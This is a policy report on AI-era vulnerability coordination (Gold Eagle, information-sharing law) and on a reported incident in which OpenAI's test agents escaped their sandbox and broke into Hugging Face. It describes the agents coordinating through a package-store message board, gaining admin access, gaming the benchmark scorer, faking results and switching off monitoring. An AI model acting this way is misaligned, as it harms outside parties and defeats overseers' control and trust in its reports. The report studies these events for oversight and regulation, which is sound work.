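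Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that a coalition asked CISA in October to also issue a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery such as pumps and valves. Hackers had attacked such equipment in the water sector that summer. But government auditors had found that agencies were not meeting existing security requirements for it, and a new directive would have the same enforcement problem.

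### Results so far

The government appears to have published no figures on how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many flaws it has confirmed or how many patches have followed. The launch statement says only that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted that the White House did not name the open-source organisations involved.

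Anthropic's voluntary programme is much more open than Gold Eagle. Its dashboard lets outsiders see, and ask about, an embarrassing gap between flaws reported and flaws patched. Gold Eagle could publish the same totals without identifying any unpatched flaws. The most useful additions would be the number of duplicate reports it removed and the time from report to patch, which would show whether a central body works better than direct contact between finders and maintainers.

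In August, Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, asked for a baseline. Without one, she said, "nobody will ever know if this helped". If the number of patches rises next year, officials will want to credit Gold Eagle, but the rise could equally come from better AI tools for writing patches.

### Whether the government needed a new body

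Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks it did not. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already "doing a great job". Congress had also assigned CISA to alert people to vulnerabilities. The Trump administration then cut the agency's staff, ended an important mechanism for working with companies and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos would rehire the staff and rebuild the relationships.

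Moussouris is more hopeful. She says a clearinghouse that checks findings before they reach maintainers, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected has "real value if it is executed well". But she doubts it can do much to coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and contacting maintainers directly. She thinks stopping federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans is more realistic.

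Experience with Claude Mythos gives each of them some support. Mozilla found and fixed hundreds of flaws in its browser without a clearinghouse, and a new federal body would have added little. Volunteer maintainers have done much worse, through no fault of their own, because they have been overloaded with reports that were sometimes duplicates.

False reports may be a smaller problem than the clearinghouse's designers expected. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, called the concern about validation "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Anthropic's figures from May partly support him. Most of the flaws that its model rated high or critical were real, but many deserved a lower rating, so maintainers need help deciding which real flaws to fix first. Officials may be well placed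 to help, because they know more than volunteers do about which systems foreign spies and criminal gangs are attacking.

Stamos and Moussouris both object to the Treasury's leadership and differ mainly on whether Gold Eagle is worth having while CISA remains short of staff. CISA could remove duplicates and route fixes if it had enough people, and Gold Eagle already runs on a platform that CISA sponsors.

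### Analysts, the Treasury and a store of secrets

Gold Eagle also depends on CERT/CC's staff, and Moussouris warns that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts for a programme this large. Reports could then wait for weeks or months. Her concern is plausible, since Anthropic alone sent maintainers about 21 reports a day between 22 May and 2 November. Only a fraction of such reports would go through VINCE, and software can remove obvious duplicates, but a person still has to settle the dispute when a finder calls a flaw critical and the software's maker calls it harmless. If the finder counted from the day of submission, a two-month wait for an analyst would use up most of a 90-day disclosure period.

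The administration had a reason to choose the Treasury, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. A bank's security team may already know officials there. Most software makers and researchers do not, and Moussouris argues that they have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA. The choice could even put off some banks. The Treasury houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, so a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems is telling the department that contains its regulator. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned of this kind of exposure, to regulators or to lawsuits.

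A successful clearinghouse would also hold many unpatched flaws in one place. Moussouris calls this a "juicy target", because a spy who broke into VINCE could learn about weaknesses in hundreds of products without attacking each maker separately. VINCE already held sensitive reports before Gold Eagle, but the new programme increases the number and likely importance of the flaws stored there. A thief would value Anthropic's list of suspected flaws too.

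Gold Eagle could limit the damage by deleting technical details once a patch is out and letting analysts see only the cases assigned to them. It could also leave working exploits with whoever found the flaw and store only enough information to recognise duplicates. That would make validation harder, since the quickest way to confirm a flaw is to run the exploit. Some companies may also worry that the NSA, one of the agencies the Treasury must consult, has reasons to keep flaws secret for use in spying.

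### Lightwell, Akrites and Athena

Companies and non-profits started clearinghouses of their own in 2026. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena. Stamos's confidence in private coordination depends partly on whether projects like these work.

Their sponsors have different strengths. Red Hat sells supported versions of open-source software, so it employs engineers who can write patches and has paying customers who will install them. The Linux Foundation hosts many important open-source projects and can reach their maintainers more easily than a government department. Chainguard sells hardened open-source packages, which gives it a commercial interest in fixing them quickly but also a reason to serve its own customers first. The government has no product to sell and can warn organizations that aren't customers of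 any private sponsor, such as a small water company, but it has little of the private sponsors' experience in repairing open-source code.

Having four clearinghouses could lead to duplicate reports, which they are supposed to prevent. If one researcher reports a flaw to Akrites and another reports it to Gold Eagle, the maintainer will hear about it twice unless the two bodies compare their lists. Comparing lists means sharing details of unpatched flaws, which gives attackers more places to steal them from. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the projects will work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". In August it was still unclear how Gold Eagle would fit into such a flowchart.

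The number of public and private schemes is still growing. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another Wiley Rein alert, mentions a California programme, announced in August, to detect vulnerabilities and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. It also advises companies to check their legal protection before joining any of these schemes. For most of the schemes, that protection depends on an eleven-year-old law that is close to expiring.

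### Legal protection for sharing

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 because sharing a security problem can harm the company that shares it. A regional bank, for example, might worry that customers will sue, that its regulator will use the report against it, that the details will leak, or that working with rival banks on a response will look like collusion.

The Act deals with each of these concerns. It protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, which it defines to include security vulnerabilities. This protection also covers sharing defensive measures, such as a way to block an attack, and a company's monitoring of its own network. The Act gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on cybersecurity, limits how regulators can use the information companies share, and keeps that information confidential.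 These protections apply to sharing between companies as well as with the government, so they matter to the private clearinghouses too.

These protections have limits. The Act protects the sharing itself, and would not excuse a bank that reported a flaw and then left it open for a year. Wiley Rein advises companies to consult a lawyer if they are unsure whether their work with Gold Eagle is fully covered. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO that there was little detail about the protections for companies that report flaws voluntarily. He wants Congress to amend the law so that companies don't suffer for reporting their own problems.

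The senior administration official at the launch said that the Act had made Gold Eagle possible, and that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". If the Act lapsed, VINCE would keep running and anyone could still send a report, but a cautious company lawyer might tell the security team to wait before reporting a flaw. Other users of the same software would not learn about the flaw in the meantime.

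The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December in a short-term spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want to extend its protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Trump administration also wants a renewal lasting several years.

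The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). On 8 December, three days before the next expiry, House leaders introduced a spending bill with another short extension. Paul is leaving the chairmanship, and Democrats will take control of the committee in 2027, so a longer renewal may become easier. Until one passes, a company deciding whether to join Gold Eagle can't be sure that its legal protection will last until the flaw is fixed.

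## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Gold Eagle depends on companies choosing to report flaws, and the prerelease framework depends on them choosing to submit models. In July 2026, about five weeks after President Trump signed the order behind both, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI largely decided for itself whom to tell and how much.

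### Warnings before the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden flag, much as in AISI's capture-the-flag tests. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which was connected to the internet.

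Agents had been misusing that store for two months. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the problem to training runs in May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this around then.

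On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the store on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account, took the store offline and blocked the flaw. They reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response did not know about the message board, even though on-call staff had identified it on 27 June.

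OpenAI had treated the episode as a product vulnerability and handled that part well, telling the product's maker within about a day. But it had not treated its agents' repeated escapes from their test environment as an incident that might happen again.

### The attack of 8 to 13 July

The agents regained internet access and built a new message board on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face login credentials online and posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and within hours they were running their own commands there. They ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Its investigators later recovered records of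 about 17,600 actions, according to the company's account as quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. They continued after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster there. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

### METR's investigation

The best evidence on the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

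OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with its safeguards on. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join.

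METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for all their tasks. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and because of it they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

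The motive matters for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet could have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers. But the trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

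METR's account of the agents' motive is less certain than its counts of agents. It inferred the motive from what the agents wrote, and it could not read all of it. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Excerpts that OpenAI published separately do support the account of motive. The counts are fairly reliable because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to transcripts and found that their data covered nearly all the relevant activity.

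OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. It set the dates, agreed on seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it responded properly. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader argued that serious incidents should lead to compulsory investigations, with the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the team back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts for the last visit. But nobody outside the company has published a comparable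 review of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

### Who found out, and who had to be told

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. When it published the disclosure, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model had carried it out.

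OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own role three days later, after an alert on 19 July about strange activity in its research systems. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack, and announced this on 21 July.

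OpenAI and Hugging Face each detected the attack on their own systems, and they found the connection by comparing credentials. Two differing accounts of the discovery are therefore each partly right. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity, while California's attorney general later wrote that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

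No law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the public. Any duty under breach-notification rules fell mainly on Hugging Face, which promised to contact affected customers and partners "as required". The break-in may not have met the thresholds in California's reporting law for frontier developers. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI mentions contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected companies, but no report to a regulator.

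OpenAI went public within a day of understanding what had happened, so a law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have changed little. The damaging delay came earlier. If the law had required OpenAI to report any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one, the reporting period would have begun by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The United Kingdom plans to collect reports of near misses, which might include such an escape.

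The companies also decided how much detail to publish. Hugging Face released a long technical account on 28 July, when OpenAI had added only short updates to its first statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence (ITPro, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI published its full report six weeks after the attack ended, but it reported software flaws sooner. By late July, JFrog's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

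During the investigation, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. A company under attack cannot wait for an AI developer to check its identity, so such programmes help only victims that have already joined.

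### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's case was unusual in scale, but other companies had similar accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR noted that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. An earlier METR report had also documented incidents at all the major AI companies. In October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cited an account that put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. California's lawsuit, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, gives a figure for OpenAI alone.

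These totals count different things:

| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Four | Accounts on other companies' services that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face incident, by OpenAI's July count |
| Dozens | Cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, documented by METR before the Hugging Face report |
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, which the attorney general says the company admitted |
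| Tens of thousands | Incidents of "misaligned behavior" at frontier labs, in the account Dempsey cites |

Misaligned behaviour is a much wider category than hacking, so the largest figure does not mean that agents broke into tens of thousands of companies. An agent opening a forbidden answer file could count as one incident, and so could the whole attack on Hugging Face, so companies would need a shared definition to make their totals comparable. The totals also depend on how thoroughly each company looks for incidents. OpenAI found more misbehaviour when it rechecked old training runs with better monitors, and a company that never did this could report fewer incidents and appear safer. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

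Some of the other cases were serious, if California's complaint is correct. It alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information.

### State investigations and California's lawsuit

The states made the first official demands. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and suggested that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena for documents on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Dempsey reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, also opened an investigation, and points to an inquiry in Congress.

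A subpoena gave officials a legal right to demand documents, which METR never had. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoena with publicly available material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He sued on 16 November.

One of the two legal bases for Bonta's suit is California's unfair competition law, which forbids deceptive business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. This use of the law lets a state enforce voluntary safety promises. It could also lead companies to promise less, since a developer that publishes no claims about its test environment is harder to accuse of deception.

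The other basis is public nuisance, a condition that endangers or interferes with a whole community, such as a polluted river. Unlike computer-crime law, it does not require the state to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in. Bonta also doesn't need to wait for a disaster, because he can argue that the testing is a continuing danger. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance applies beyond land and pollution. A California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

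*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesman listed the steps OpenAI had taken since July, including detailed reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. His comparison with other labs is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence of the testing, because the owners of the tugs without radios lost in 1932 even though most of their industry had no radios either.

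Much may depend on Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The agents had already escaped in May and June, and OpenAI had found the evidence, so by the time it restarted the tests it had good reason to expect another attempt. It could not have predicted which flaw they would use or that they would choose Hugging Face. OpenAI can answer that it had tested the sandbox, that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and that this was the first known attack of its kind, but those points would be persuasive only if the escape on 8 July had been the first.

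### Rules for dangerous tests

Governments want developers to test models for hacking ability before release. These tests are most informative with the safeguards off, but removing the safeguards also makes testing riskier than ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A rule meant to reduce the risk of AI attacks could therefore increase it if the rule only requires testing.

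Isolation failed because only one piece of software stood between the agents and the internet. OpenAI has since promised controls that would keep agents off the internet even if any single component were compromised. Testers could go further by preloading the packages an agent may need and running tests without a live connection. Some tests would then be less realistic, because real attackers can look things up, but a developer could reserve live connections for models that have behaved well without them.

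OpenAI's failure to use its monitoring software on these tests is harder to excuse. The software, which reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, already existed, and OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Testers have a reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse, because refusals hide its ability. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, because it doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for tests and training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

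The agents' interest in tampering is a reason to be cautious about relying on monitoring. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied considered altering their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a false record could mislead people too. According to the California suit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A useful rule would require testers to keep monitors and logs on systems the agents cannot reach.

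Someone must also be willing to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have halted the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. The company has also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

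Government testers need similar rules. METR cites an incident report from Britain's AISI about unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. In the United States, the reported security measures in the framework under Executive Order 14409 prevent people from gaining unauthorised access to the model, but do not necessarily stop the model from escaping.

Strict containment takes time and money, and it delayed some of OpenAI's work after the attack. The company temporarily stopped part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. No American law required its competitors to adopt the same controls before their next tests.

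## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Congress

OpenAI chose what to publish about the Hugging Face break-in, even though California, its home state, had a law on reporting serious AI accidents. That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. On 10 August, an official of the agency that receives the reports told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a reportable incident in the same words as SB 53.

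### Two nearly identical laws

SB 53 is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies and a way to shut their models down. SB 53, Wiener's second bill, left out both requirements, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state lets them design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence behind them and gives officials the power to check.

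New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

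Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold President Biden used in 2023. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties. The comparison below uses the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

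| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's universities |
| What they must publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a report with each new model | The same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" |
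| Reportable incidents | Four categories of "critical safety incident" | The same four |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
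| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The same, with summaries from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | No provision of its own |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The company writes its own framework but must then follow it, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This duty covers unreleased models, like the research model that took part in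 the Hugging Face attack.

The penalties in both acts apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but can't be fined under either act if it doesn't. Even for the smallest company that California can fine, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the new office's costs.

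The whistleblower protections in California's act cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had limited who qualifies. The act protects these employees if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not if they go to a journalist. An engineer at OpenAI who came across the agents' message board while doing unrelated work would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

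Incident reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and says whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to demand more. That could be a serious weakness, because California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators even after he served a subpoena (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The Carnegie report says California should make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. New York's office is better placed, since it can write regulations and consider requiring further information after an incident.

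Both deadlines also depend on the developer noticing what happened. A company with poor monitoring can go for months without having to report anything. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that AI developers failed to detect most of the recent break-ins until long afterwards. New York's "reasonable belief" test helps a little, because a company can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a formal conclusion, but the deadline still applies only once the company has seen the facts.

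### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's revenue makes it a large developer, and the models involved were among its most capable, so they almost certainly passed the computing threshold. The question is whether the events of July fit any of the four categories. The two states' definitions match, so the same analysis applies to both, although New York's act was not yet in force.

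**Stolen or altered weights.** Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents copied private code from Hugging Face and took administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI, but nobody was hurt. The injury requirement would also exclude much worse cases, such as a foreign spy copying the complete weights of OpenAI's best model, because copying a file doesn't injure anyone.

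**Loss of control.** The agents left their test environment and attacked another company without instructions, so OpenAI had clearly lost control of them. But the incident falls into this category only if it also caused death or bodily injury.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or certain crimes.

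The agents' conduct fits this description well because they escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack with no person directing it. Neither law requires anyone at the company to have intended harm. Intent could matter if a state relied on the list of crimes, which includes theft, because theft normally requires an intent to keep what was taken. The state can avoid that problem by relying on the word "cyberattack", which neither law defines.

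The break-in is excluded because the harm was too small. Nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, and neither law counts losses in the value of a company's shares. A lawyer might argue that a small actual harm counts if the same event could foreseeably have become a catastrophe. The wording leaves some room for this, since the category refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and sets no minimum. But the strict reading is more natural, because a risk of mass harm has normally materialised only when mass harm occurs.

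**Deceiving the developer.** This category has no injury or damage threshold, which makes it the only one under which the break-in might plausibly have been reportable. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Each part is open to argument:

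| Element | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Some agents faked results, and many considered altering their records | The agents mainly wanted to fool the test's scorer |
| Subverting controls or monitoring | They escaped the sandbox and coordinated through a message board | They escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which is not necessarily deception |
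| Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception of OpenAI | OpenAI had removed safeguards to see how far the models would go |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company together | The actual damage was limited, and most of the faked results were small trials |

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category, and it covers only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour in question. If an agent injured someone during a hacking test, the developer would still have to report the loss of control. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

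Cal OES told legislators on 10 August that the break-in fell below the threshold, before METR and OpenAI had published their detailed reports and before the evidence on faked records was public. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, still considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article carried by Lost Coast Outpost.

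The agency's conclusion is probably right for three of the categories and debatable for the fourth. The California Attorney General says OpenAI disclosed in October that the agents could switch off its monitoring. That ability fits the deception category better than the break-in does. If the agents used deception to switch off the monitoring, and did so outside a test for such behavior, the only element left to dispute would be whether this increased catastrophic risk.

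If such events were reportable, OpenAI would have had to report the attack by 23 July under New York's rule and by 4 August in California, since it worked out its role on 20 July. Both dates fall after OpenAI's own announcement. If the June escape, which on-call staff traced on 27 June, had also been reportable, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, eight days before the agents got back onto the internet. California's would have been 12 July, the day after they broke into Hugging Face.

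Some people in government may have known about the incident despite the state's silence. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. But OpenAI decided when to contact them and what to tell them.

Under other parts of SB 53, the attorney general could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke its own published framework or made a materially misleading statement about it, even if no harm resulted. The caption of his November lawsuit instead cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which let him ask for much broader remedies than a capped fine.

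### Proposals to change California's law

Legislators narrowed the definition deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to the bill that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker bill to technology industry lobbying. There was a reasonable case for a high threshold, since an agency flooded with reports of minor misbehaviour might miss the serious ones. Cal OES says the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

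In August, after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues more modestly that the state could by now have been setting up compulsory audits.

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, since nobody was injured, but the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents of this kind. It would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The legislature can take up the bill when it returns in January 2027. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Newsom, who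 is about to leave office, planned an executive order to speed up the administrative preparations.

A wider duty to report would need a careful definition, because officials would learn little about which incidents mattered if a rule treated all of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control alike. One workable approach would be to require developers to report promptly whenever an agent reaches a system outside their control, and to report periodically how many escapes stayed within systems they control. The June escape would have required a prompt report because the agents had reached the internet.

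### Bills and requests in Congress

Federal proposals would go further than the state laws in some respects. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). It uses the same computing threshold as California. Compulsory audits would be the largest addition, because Wiener had to drop them from SB 53. De Mooy considers a computing threshold useful for screening models but a poor definition of risk, since later training can greatly improve a model while adding little to the total computing used.

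The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. Under SB 53, Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to legislators or the federal government but don't have to. Mandatory notification would help members of Congress, who had little success when they demanded OpenAI's records of the summer attack.

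Both proposals were still bills when De Mooy described them in August. A month later, Mission Local noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

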